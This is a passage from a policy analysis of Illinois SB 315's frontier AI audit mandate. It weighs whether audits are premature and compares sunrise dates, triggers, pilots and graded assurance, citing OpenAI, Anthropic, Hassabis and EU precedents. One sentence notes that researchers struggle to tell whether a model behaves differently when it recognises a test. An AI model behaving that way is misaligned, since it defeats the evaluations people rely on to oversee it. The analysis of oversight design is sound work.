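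The lock-in argument conflicts with NetChoice's. Bos faulted the bill for having no defined methodology, but if legislators had written one in May 2026, they would have locked that month's methods into law.

Leaving audit standards out of the statute does not remove the risk altogether, because the first large firm to publish an approach could still define "best practices" by default, and no institution would be responsible for replacing that approach. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. Developers would help create the measurements, and she thinks their influence would outlast the statute because the measurements determine what a neutral law requires in practice.

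Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, is concerned more about what audit laws require than about how audits are done. He told Capitol News Illinois that the question was whether such laws would lead to stronger governance or lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards." SB 315 is open to that criticism because auditors can improve how they check compliance, but only legislators can require them to judge whether safeguards are adequate. The risk would grow if Congress copied the Illinois clause and barred states from going further. Iwry still called the bill a positive development, so his warning is a reason to keep strengthening the law and gives little support to the trade associations, which wanted no audit duty for now.

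### Checkbox audits

An auditor has to sign a conclusion about every requirement in section 10, including those on which competent people disagree. The developer pays the auditor, and an unfavourable judgement is easy to attack when no agreed criterion supports it. A cautious auditor will therefore look for evidence nobody can dispute, such as dates, signatures and meeting minutes. Developers will learn to produce those documents, and after a few years both sides may be working hard on paperwork that has little to do with danger. If a company then uses the report to look safer than it is, critics call this audit-washing.

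Stokes made this point when she warned of "process for process's sake". In testimony to a House committee on May 26, a week before the veto request and under the same title, Bos said that audits against undefined terms would become "theater". Two of her three examples do not apply to the audit the bill requires. She objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but section 10, the only part the auditor checks, has no such ban. She also objected to a definition of child safety risk that depended on emotional distress, but the version the Senate had already passed has no such definition. Her remaining example is sound. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on whether a model acted with "no meaningful human oversight", and Bos asked whether that means a person must review every decision, or every tenth one.

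Her question also points to a weakness in the argument for waiting. Suppose a standards body settled the matter by requiring human review of every tenth decision. Auditors would then agree with one another because they would all count reviews, but a developer could pass by having a tired employee click "approve" on 10% of decisions. Precise criteria make audits more consistent, but they can also add requirements that developers meet only as a formality. The argument also has to assume that mature standards would direct auditors to what matters, and waiting longer does not guarantee that.

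The argument also assumes that documents reveal little, but in a compliance audit they can reveal a good deal. If a developer promised a biological weapons test before every release and has no record of one for its latest model, an auditor can find that important gap by reviewing documents. The argument is stronger when the auditor must assess internal controls or decide whether a public statement about risk was misleading. An auditor who only collects policies in those areas will learn little about what the company's managers do.

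Khan says the yearly audit under OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. In Illinois, by contrast, Section 10 allows only necessary redactions, so an auditor who takes it seriously should compare the published documents with the unredacted ones.

### How mature would be mature enough

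The objectors gave different answers about when a mandate would stop being premature. Bos told the House committee that audits should begin only after an independent study and the development of the "necessary foundational elements". When she requested a veto a week later, she left that offer out. Stokes wanted her four questions answered. CTA wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. Neither state requires an audit, so their experience will show how frameworks and incident reports work but reveal almost nothing about auditors.

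None of them said how many auditors would be sufficient, whose standard would count or how closely two auditors would have to agree. Without a threshold, an opponent can repeat the objection every year. If licensing has to come first, mandates could wait a long time, because the UK government has judged that a regulated profession of AI auditors may itself be premature. California, by contrast, enacted its two auditor laws within four months of the veto requests.

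A reasonable threshold for a compliance audit might be that a recognised body has explained how to apply attestation standards to a frontier AI framework, several independent firms have each completed an engagement, and two teams given the same evidence usually agree. Stokes's example of Connecticut comes closest to a test with a deadline, because the state must evaluate its verifiers by December 31, 2028. That deadline is a year after the Illinois duty begins, and no frontier developer has to take part in Connecticut's program.

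## The case for requiring audits before standards exist

Supporters of the Illinois mandate mostly agree with its critics that frontier AI auditing is immature, but they expect auditors to work out good methods by doing audits. They also doubt that developers will buy enough audits until a law requires them to.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied most directly to the trade associations in *Show Your Work* (2026), published ten days after Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The center called their argument weak and predicted that the law would be a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise, standards and methods nationwide.

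### The mandate's supporters

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, thought capable auditors already existed. He told Capitol News Illinois (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*) that he had talked to House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had researched whether companies could do the audits effectively. He cited a "developing robust ecosystem" of boutique firms, and large international accounting firms.

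Didech's answer seems to conflict with the NYU center's, since a robust ecosystem would have little need for a catalyst. The two answers are compatible if, as Scott Wisor's testimony suggested, different firms can each do part of the job, because a legal duty would then give those firms a reason to work together. Didech's claim is hard to check, though, because his quoted remarks name no firms.

Among civil-society groups, the Secure AI Project backed the audit clause, and the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI legislation, offered input on the bill's wording. The coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes lawmakers as building on a voluntary risk management framework that the federal standards institute, NIST, released in 2023. On this account, legislatures and working groups write much of the standard, so auditors don't have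 to invent all of it. California's SB 813 follows that pattern and calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers, but Illinois has no equivalent.

Two developers that would have to pay for audits also supported the bill, and both say so on their websites. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026) lists SB 315 among the laws OpenAI has supported, along with independent audits in a bill Massachusetts is considering. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step. His July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026), names independent audits as a core element that state laws should share.

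But in July Lehane also said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI was therefore endorsing state audits of compliance more than state judgements about whether models are safe. By September he was backing SB 813, whose verifiers would assess AI risks, although he still preferred federal rules for such work. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities.

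Anthropic's website gives less direct support for the audit clause. Its *Policy* page lists SB 315 among the transparency laws the company advocated for, without mentioning audits. But Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability" on the day the House passed it, according to Capitol News Illinois. Anthropic has also proposed a law that would require more demanding outside scrutiny than Illinois does.

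### How demand could produce standards

An audit firm has to hire specialists and set up secure ways to handle confidential material before it earns its first fee. That investment is risky when audits are voluntary because clients can cancel the next year. A legal requirement would reduce the risk because developers would have to hire an auditor.

Paid audit work would also bring up the disputes that standards need to settle. Suppose a developer promised to run a safety test before release, and the auditor finds that staff ran it on a nearly finished version of the model. The developer says the later changes were trivial. The auditor must decide whether that counts as keeping the promise, and the next auditor with the same problem can look at that decision. After several such cases, a professional body would have a specific question to answer and some experience to draw on. A committee writing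 standards before anyone had done an audit would have to guess which questions mattered.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, made the investment argument while the European Union was drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They wanted outside assessment before release to be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The default would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market, and the exemption would protect developers while assessors were scarce. They noted that the EU already required yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, though that assessment field was also young.

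The final Code has a similar exemption, but SB 315 has none. A developer that didn't want an assessor could exploit such an exemption by offering poor terms for four weeks and reporting that nobody had accepted.

Soder and Oueslati did not expect demand alone to be enough, and also asked for an accreditation scheme, grants and competitions for assessors, and more government capacity to evaluate models. In its blueprint, OpenAI similarly asks Congress to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation fund emerging assessment organisations and certify assessors. Illinois created demand for audits but did not provide funding or certification for assessors.

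There are early signs of a response. Two days after the signing, and almost 18 months before the duty begins, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised developers to begin identifying qualified evaluators and working out what a credible audit would involve, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring 2026). A signed contract would be much better evidence than this advice.

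A bigger problem is that the law may create little demand for audits. There are roughly five developers to audit. If each paid an illustrative $3 million a year, auditors would share about $15 million. That could support several specialist teams but probably not a profession with its own exams and inspectors. The law requires one audit per company, and only for companies above the revenue threshold, so demand would not necessarily rise with the number of models above the Illinois computing threshold. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

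Audit requirements in more states could increase demand for audits, though perhaps by less than supporters hope. OpenAI wants common standards so that audits work across jurisdictions, and a developer might then be able to use one audit in several states. This would help a shared standard emerge, but it would also limit the fees available to the auditors who have to develop it.

### Why the first auditors might be the cheapest

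A developer that must buy an audit may not want a thorough one. If the law accepts both a two-week document check and a four-month investigation, the document check will cost less and will probably find fewer problems. Careful auditors could lose clients to quick ones, and the industry created by the mandate would then adopt the quick auditors' methods.

Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) acknowledges this danger, warning that companies may engage in "evaluator shopping" to find the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, at least in high-stakes cases. Paying evaluators from a common industry fund could keep them from depending on the companies they examine.

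Supporters of SB 315 can point to weaker protections in the Act. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts, and that developers can't tie auditors' pay to the outcome. The pay rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different firm the year after an unfavourable report.

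The Transparency Coalition's argument relies partly on auditors' need to protect their reputations. It compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But auditors' reputations suffer only when someone discovers their mistakes. Andersen's came to light because Enron failed so publicly. An AI auditor could overlook a skipped safety test for years without anything going visibly wrong.

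Demand for audits alone is a weak reason to expect good standards. The argument is much stronger if outsiders can also compare auditors' work. Illinois helps a little by requiring auditors to describe their methods, but nobody is responsible for comparing the reports and judging which method was better.

### Auditing a developer's own promises

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but argues that the Illinois audit is "relatively modest" because an auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own framework doesn't have to resolve that disagreement. The law firm Akerman likewise calls SB 315 "intentionally modest".

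This is the best answer to the claim that the audits are impossible. It also gives the public, which now has only the company's word, another reason to believe that the company did what it promised.

However, a developer can write promises that are almost impossible to break. For example, one laboratory states that "we may also solicit external expert input," a commitment it would meet even if it consulted no one. The center quotes this statement and concedes that such commitments cannot be meaningfully audited.

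Mandatory audits could make this worse. A company's lawyers will know that an auditor may expose a broken promise and that the state may then seek a penalty. The obvious precaution is to change "will" to "may" in its framework before the first audit. A developer with a demanding framework would take a legal risk that competitors with vaguer frameworks had avoided.

Supporters have partial replies. Illinois requires a framework to cover specific topics, so a developer can't delete the section on danger thresholds. An auditor can also report which promises were too vague to test. Even if the auditor found no breach, publishing that list would embarrass the company and help legislators decide what to tighten. On the day the House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Crowell & Moring. This suggests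 that developers respond to a law before its deadline, but not that they will make more precise promises.

The NYU center also suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would partly make up for the Act's failure to name a standard-setter. It urges other states to set substantive standards for safety frameworks. Someone would then have to decide what a good framework contains, which weakens the claim that auditors can get by without agreed science. A compliance audit is therefore a reasonable place to begin, but its value depends heavily on how precise the frameworks become.

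Anthropic's proposal would almost reverse this division of work. Developers would certify their own compliance with their frameworks and face penalties for material misrepresentation. Outside evaluators would have the harder task of assessing risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would have to start within six months after the law is enacted, even though Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist.

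Requiring audits before standards exist is less risky if the evaluator publishes a reasoned review instead of a pass or fail. The review would discuss whether the developer's risk report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and where the evaluator disagreed. Readers could learn from two such reviews even if the reviewers reached different conclusions. The lack of standards would matter far more under one of Anthropic's options for enforcement, in which an agency could seek fines or limits on deployment after an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. A company facing those consequences could fairly object that another equally qualified evaluator might disagree.

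### Who controls a voluntary audit

Developers already invite outsiders to test their models, but the company decides what those outsiders see. It could ask for a biology test but not a security review, allow three days for the work, and keep an unfavourable report to itself. Critics of the mandate could argue that this testing can grow without a law, but the company would still control it.

Soder and Oueslati compare a developer that relies on internal testing to someone who writes a test and then grades their own answers. They argue that assessors of general-purpose models have unusually wide discretion over method, which gives a company with a commercial interest in the result many ways to influence it. If the company invites an outside assessor, it no longer grades itself, but the assessor may still have to accept the company's choice of tests.

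They also doubt that customers will force developers to do better. A car manufacturer can demand extensive certification from its suppliers, but a European startup building on a large AI company's model usually has to take the terms offered, so it has little power to insist on an independent assessment.

| Decision | Voluntary audit | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The developer decides | The duties in section 10 | Models, safeguards and four listed risks |
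| When to do it | The developer decides | Every year, on dates the developer arranges | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment |
| Who does it | The developer decides | The developer chooses, within rules on competence and conflicts | The developer chooses, with random assignment as an option |
| What to publish | The developer decides | The developer publishes a summary within 30 days and may redact the report | The evaluator publishes a review, leaving out confidential information |

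A useful side effect of the Illinois rules on scope and publication is that a missing audit report will be a warning sign after 2028. When audits are voluntary, nobody can tell whether a company without a published report had a bad audit or no audit.

A mandate could reduce the candor that voluntary audits allow. A company that wants to learn about its weaknesses may let outsiders speak freely to its engineers, but if the findings could lead to a penalty, its lawyers may insist on attending every interview. A developer could still commission a private review as well, though some would probably decide that the mandatory audit was enough. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for developers that would otherwise invite no auditors, and weaker for those that already give outsiders more access than a mandate would require.

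Anthropic's proposal gives outside evaluators more freedom to speak than Illinois does. Evaluators would have to withhold confidential details but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. A similar rule in Illinois would make it harder for a company to cooperate poorly with evaluators and then publish a reassuring summary.

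### Whether developers can delay maturity

To develop better methods, auditors need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, all of which developers control. Developers can also supply much of the money. If a legislature waits for mature methods before requiring audits, developers can delay the requirement by refusing to provide access or funding. Even without bad faith, they might refuse in order to protect trade secrets or keep engineers on other work, and the effect on auditors would be the same.

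State legislative history gives this argument some support. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. California legislators cut theirs in September 2025 after technology firms called it overly burdensome, according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. A trade association that helps defeat one audit mandate can cite the resulting shortage of auditors when it opposes the next.

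But these episodes show companies resisting a legal duty, which is different from withholding access to keep the field immature. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported SB 315, and both want public money or pooled funds for assessors, which is evidence against a united industry strategy. And developers aren't responsible for every gap in the science, since researchers with complete access would still struggle to establish whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

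Compulsory audits might therefore speed up the parts of the field that depend on access, such as checking internal approvals, but do little for the hardest measurement problems. They also won't end arguments about access, since an Illinois developer can dispute whether a document is "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Under one enforcement option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could treat giving an evaluator too little time or access as a violation, which would give the developer a stronger reason to cooperate.

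### Incumbents and the $500 million threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 might make a sceptic more suspicious of the bill, because incumbents may welcome a rule that burdens their competitors more than it burdens them. An established company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over large revenues, while a smaller rival may have to delay a product to pay for them.

Supporters mainly reply by pointing to the revenue threshold. Lehane says frontier safety rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not startups, small developers or researchers, and the threshold largely achieves this.

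It doesn't remove the advantage altogether. If an audit cost $5 million, again for illustration, a company just above the threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01%. The smaller company could still afford the audit.

Anthropic's proposal would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever their revenue, and would set the threshold for training compute at a tenth of Illinois's. This would cover a well-funded lab with no product to sell. Such a lab might well be a rival to Anthropic, but it could afford an audit.

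Soder and Oueslati argue that smaller developers could benefit from mandatory assessment. Large companies can employ their own cybersecurity experts and social scientists, but smaller ones rely more on outside specialists, who should become cheaper and more numerous as the market grows. Startups that build products on other companies' models would also get independent information about those models. These benefits are plausible, but in Illinois they depend on a market of about five clients growing enough to lower prices.

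The incumbent objection is more convincing when it concerns future laws. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to adopt a national framework with yearly compliance audits and then override state laws on the same risks. Lehane has also warned states about "policy creep". A company could sincerely support a modest audit and still hope it replaces something stricter. Anthropic, by contrast, opposes displacing state laws unless the federal regime is at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. The two companies' support for SB 315 is therefore weak evidence of how much further each would let the states go.

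### What early audits would have to deliver

Supporters' case can hold even if the first audits are flawed. The audits must either tell people enough to justify drawbacks such as fees, staff time and the risk of false assurance, or improve quickly enough that better later reports make up for poor early ones.

An early audit would be informative if it revealed a skipped test, a promise nobody could check, or a developer that had obstructed the auditor. A clean report could also be useful if the auditor had looked hard enough to find such problems. If the first reports mostly list policies and meetings, the case for early audits would depend on later ones being better. By the second or third year, auditors should then be testing records more thoroughly, explaining their judgements better, and agreeing more often when they see similar evidence.

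Supporters have been as vague about what would count as failure as critics have been about what would count as maturity. The NYU center comes closest, saying that the Illinois mandate will fulfil its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks and auditors strengthen their methods, but it gives no date for either. Without a date, a supporter could excuse every disappointing report as part of the learning process.

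The Illinois emergency management agency could help by using the yearly reports it must produce from 2029 to compare the first audits. Legislators may not learn much about the audits until the second report, because an auditor hired during 2028 may not finish before the first report is due.

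## The case for passing audit duties now and applying them later

A legislature that agrees with critics that frontier audits are immature, and with supporters that demand will help them mature, can enact the duty now and apply it later. California lawmakers tried this in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), acknowledged complaints that the audit market was underdeveloped but still proposed annual audits starting in 2030, after a "four-year runway".

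The complaints came partly from public comments on a draft report by Governor Newsom's expert working group. Commenters cited missing evaluation standards, weak measurement science and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee answered that governments should encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces don't support them, and that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe. Passing an audit requirement now would give auditors a reason to enter the market, and delaying its effective date would spare developers from penalties while auditors were still scarce.

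Legislators can postpone or soften an audit duty in several ways. The choice affects who decides when the duty takes effect, what happens if nobody ever writes a standard, and how developers behave in the meantime.

### A fixed date

The simplest sunrise clause sets a fixed date. In SB 315, that date is January 1, 2028, about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the bill. Because the legislature set the date, developers and auditors can't postpone it by working slowly, although they can lobby for an amendment. If nobody has written a standard for frontier audits by then, the duty begins anyway and auditors have to rely on general attestation rules.

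A known start date gives developers a reason to prepare. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that they consider whether firms from neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, could acquire the necessary expertise by 2028. It also suggests drawing up rules for auditors' access to confidential material well in advance. Cooley, another law firm, recommends building governance structures early, because they can take a long time to design. It also recommends keeping consistent records of model evaluations and incidents, which the first auditor will need.

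Companies may also use the delay to protect themselves. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets clients keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. A distant date also makes it easy to put off preparing. Latham & Watkins tells developers that already comply with the California and New York laws that Illinois will require no significant new spending for more than a year.

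Nobody seems to have calculated how long the wait should be. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois wait as roughly a year and a half for the AI safety community to build auditing expertise. California's committee wanted more than four years for a similar audit, but didn't explain why the market would need four years rather than two or six.

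### What became of earlier audit clauses

The history of three earlier bills gives sponsors little reason to hope that a late start would also make an audit mandate easier to pass.

At the start of June 2024, SB 1047, California's predecessor to SB 53, contained an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes amendments that made auditing compulsory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was much harsher than the Illinois duty. If the state had accredited no auditors by then, its delay would have prevented developers from lawfully releasing new covered models.

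Legislators later replaced the certificate with an annual audit. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, two years sooner than the certificate requirement would have started. The new duty was easier to meet because a release no longer depended on an auditor's approval. The bill also made a new state board responsible for setting auditing standards.

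Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". The passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later reproduced do not mention a shortage of auditors.

The committee added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025. Auditors would have judged whether the developer followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices. The clarity check, which SB 315 lacks, would have helped with promises too vague to break. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 before enactment, even though the audits would not have begun for more than four years.

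New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, has no audit duty, and it is unclear whether the version that passed both houses had one. In July 2025, soon after that vote, the California committee described the bill as requiring independent audits. However, the committee's footnote links to print A, and New York bills get a new letter with each amendment, so the text that passed may have been different.

| Bill and version | What it required | Planned start | What became of it |
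|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, text of June 5, 2024 | Optional accreditation for auditors | No audit duty | The committee made audits compulsory |
| SB 1047, committee amendments of June 2024 | A certificate from a state-accredited auditor before use or release | January 1, 2028 | Legislators replaced it with an annual audit |
| SB 1047, later text | An annual independent audit of compliance | January 1, 2026 | Newsom vetoed the bill |
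| SB 53, text of July 8, 2025 | No audit | None | The committee added a clause |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 2025 | An annual audit of compliance with the safety protocol, and of its clarity | 2030 | Lawmakers removed the clause |
| RAISE Act, as the California committee described it in July 2025 | An independent audit of compliance | The committee gave no date | The enacted law has no audit duty |
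| SB 315 | An annual audit of compliance | January 1, 2028 | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

The audit clause with the longest delay failed, while the Illinois clause passed with a much shorter one. There are too few cases to draw a firm lesson, and the politics differed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and AI capabilities had advanced considerably in the year since the SB 53 debate. Still, sponsors shouldn't count on a delay to win over opponents, and a better reason to offer one is that auditors need the time.

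### A trigger condition

A legislature can have the audit duty begin after an event, such as the publication of a standard, rather than on a fixed date. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this in an essay on July 14, 2026, about a week after Pritzker signed SB 315. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the essay as a "personal manifesto", so the proposal isn't necessarily Google's policy.

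Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The plan has two stages:

1. Developers voluntarily share their frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
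2. Once the testing protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", the government could quickly make it compulsory. A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

These are tests of models, not audits of companies, although Hassabis also wants the body to encourage third-party auditors who could help with the assessments. A legislature could use the same two stages for audits. OpenAI's federal blueprint has a similar trigger for government testing.

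Whoever decides that the testing protocol is effective controls when testing becomes mandatory. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide, how they would measure effectiveness, or by what date testing must become mandatory. If the standards body decided, it would be judging its own protocol. If nobody ever judged the protocol effective, testing would remain voluntary permanently.

He also wants the body to update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter at first, because they quickly become outdated as models improve. That is sensible, but it makes the condition harder to meet. By the time researchers had shown that one version worked, the body might have replaced it. The decision would have to depend on whether the body was good at producing tests, which is difficult to prove in a short trial.

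A trigger gives developers mixed incentives before audit duties apply. A company that expects to pass has a reason to share its models and help improve the tests, since mandatory audits would hold its competitors to the same standard. A company that expects to fail has a reason to look for flaws in the protocol, and it will usually find some because the tests are so new.

There is a good argument for waiting on Hassabis's plan, because a faulty test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through with official approval. Mistakes in a compliance audit that ends in a published report have milder consequences, so a legislature can reasonably ask for less proof before requiring one.

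### A trigger with a latest date

The European Union considered combining a trigger with a deadline. Its AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. But the technical standards that would help companies comply were late.

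In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission asked lawmakers to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other compliance tools. Once the Commission decided that these were ready, companies would have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no such decision in time, the duties would have started anyway on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

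Lawmakers dropped the trigger and made the two latest dates fixed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) lists them as the new dates for high-risk duties.

The change matters only if the standards are ready early. If they are very late or never come, companies face the same start date under the proposal and the final law. To bring forward the December 2027 date, the Commission would have had to make its decision before June 2 of that year. By giving up the chance of an earlier start, lawmakers gave companies certainty about when to prepare.

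According to Cooley, the high-risk duties require providers of certain systems to complete conformity assessments, which check a system against legal requirements, and to maintain technical documentation, risk management and monitoring. These duties differ from frontier audits, and many providers can do the conformity assessment themselves. The Omnibus is a useful precedent for drafting start dates, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an outsider can audit a company like OpenAI.

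A date set in a statute can also change. The EU had enacted a date of August 2026 but postponed it when the standards ran late. Developers in Illinois may expect a similar delay and prepare less thoroughly than if they believed the 2028 date would hold.

If the law sets a latest date for the audit duty to apply, whoever controls the trigger can bring the duty forward but cannot delay it indefinitely. The date also gives developers less reason to obstruct the standard, because a company that does so gains some delay at most and then has to undergo an audit without the guidance it helped to hold up.

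A California bill used a related device, a default that applies until a regulator acts. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill let a state agency redefine which models the law covered, starting in 2027. If the agency adopted no regulation in time, the bill's original definition stayed in force until it did. An audit law could likewise apply the accountants' attestation standards until a named body publishes something more specific, so that auditors always have rules to follow.

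### A pilot phase

In a pilot, a few auditors and developers try out audits before the duty applies to everyone. Connecticut's programme for verification organisations will do this from 2027, and the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would serve much the same purpose.

The legislature can set the length of a pilot, but a voluntary pilot produces useful evidence only if developers choose to take part. Companies with good records are the most likely to volunteer. Their experience would show whether auditors can work with a cooperative client, but much less about how auditors would deal with one that withholds documents. If the pilot ends without an agreed standard, no further step is required unless the law already specifies one. Connecticut must evaluate its programme, but no audit duty begins automatically afterwards.

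A pilot could test directly whether audit standards are mature. Two teams could separately examine the same developer's records, decide whether it had followed its framework, and then compare their conclusions. If they disagreed about whether a skipped test was a material deviation, standard-setters would know that they had to define "material deviation." One developer and two audit firms would be enough to start.

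Developers may be more open in a pilot if the findings can't lead to a penalty. But they might also show auditors only their best-run projects. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring participation and having the auditors choose which releases to examine.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes California's SB 53 as generating evidence that can inform later policy, which makes the law a sort of pilot. It also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. But SB 53 requires no audits, so the evidence it produces on audits will mostly concern the documents that auditors would examine rather than the auditors.

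### Assurance that rises in steps

A legislature can require audits early and let them be less thorough at first. California did this in SB 253, its 2023 climate disclosure law, which calls for limited assurance on emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy from 2026, and reasonable assurance from 2030. A frontier AI law could likewise require limited assurance in 2028 and reasonable assurance two years later.

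The legislature controls both dates if it writes them into the law. It could instead let a regulator decide when auditors are ready for the higher level of assurance, but the second step would then depend on a trigger, with the same risk that the regulator would never act. If no frontier standard ever appeared, a fixed second date would pressure auditors to give opinions they could not support, while a trigger would leave them at limited assurance.

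Developers would have an incentive to fix problems in the early years. Suppose a company's access log has gaps. An auditor giving limited assurance might miss them, but the company would know that a later auditor would test whether the log was complete, so it would have a reason to repair its logging system before then.

Starting with limited assurance and raising the level later doesn't fit SB 315 as written, because the auditor's report must contain more than a practitioner can normally deliver with limited assurance. To set a lower level for the first years, legislators would have to require less in the report and check that the profession's current rules allow such an engagement.

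The level of assurance could also vary by subject. An auditor might give reasonable assurance that a developer published its framework changes on time, since dates are easy to check, but only limited assurance about its internal controls. The report would have to make the difference obvious, because a reader who sees one signature at the end may assume that the auditor was equally confident about everything.

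### A grace period on penalties

Alternatively, a law can start audits on time but delay penalties. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did this in a narrow form. A developer that unknowingly broke the law without creating a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe, for example by publishing a report late, would have had 30 days after notice from the attorney general to correct the violation before facing a penalty.

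The legislature controls when the audits begin, and the attorney general has some control over the penalty for a failure. If no standard is ever developed, the audits continue and legislators only have to decide how long to remain lenient.

A grace period would address the concern that a developer could owe $1 million because it couldn't find a qualified auditor. Illinois could suspend that penalty during 2028 for any company that documented a genuine search. Developers that found an auditor would still have to be audited. Some companies might make only a token search, so the attorney general would need to check whether they had offered auditors a realistic fee and enough access.

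Leniency is easier to justify for mistakes a company can correct, such as a missing document it can publish within 30 days, than for those it can't, such as releasing a model without first testing it for biological weapons risks. If penalties for skipping that test were also suspended, a developer might treat the first year's requirements as optional. But it would still have to publish the auditor's finding, which some companies might fear more than the penalty.

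### A standard that arrives two years late

Suppose a legislature expects a frontier audit standard to appear on January 1, 2028, but it actually appears on January 1, 2030. Five developers are covered, and each must begin one audit a year once the duty applies. The legislature could have chosen:

- a fixed start on January 1, 2028
- a pure trigger, with the duty starting six months after publication
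- the same trigger with a latest date, so that the duty starts six months after publication or on January 1, 2029, whichever comes first

| Rule | Duty starts | Audits begun before the standard appears | If the standard never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | January 1, 2028 | 10 | Audits continue under general attestation rules |
| Pure trigger | July 1, 2030 | 0 | The duty never starts |
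| Trigger with a latest date | January 1, 2029 | 5 | The duty still starts on January 1, 2029 |

With the fixed date, auditors will do ten audits without a specialised standard, and some will probably be poor. But the people writing the standard will have ten published reports to learn from, including any disagreements about what counts as a material deviation.

The pure trigger avoids all ten, but it leaves the people writing the standard with only voluntary audits to study, which could delay the standard further. This example assumes a fixed publication date, though in practice the date would depend partly on how many audits people had done.

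The trigger with a latest date gives auditors an extra year to prepare and still produces five reports before the standard appears, but it gives up the first five audits. The legislature has to decide whether the extra year is worth that loss. It may well be if auditors spend 2028 hiring specialists and running a pilot. If they just wait for the standard, audits will begin in 2029 in much the same conditions as in 2028.

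If the body published the standard early, on January 1, 2027, both triggers would start the duty that July, six months before the fixed date. A trigger is therefore most useful to a legislature that thinks the standard might come sooner than expected. When the standard comes late, as in the EU, the duty starts on the latest date the law allows, just as it would without a trigger.

### Whether a date only moves the problem

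Critics can object that a sunrise clause only moves the shortage of standards from 2026 to 2028. The Illinois Act is vulnerable to this objection because it assigns nobody to write an audit standard before the duty begins. If nobody writes one in those two years, auditors would have about as little guidance as they do now, but developers would face penalties.

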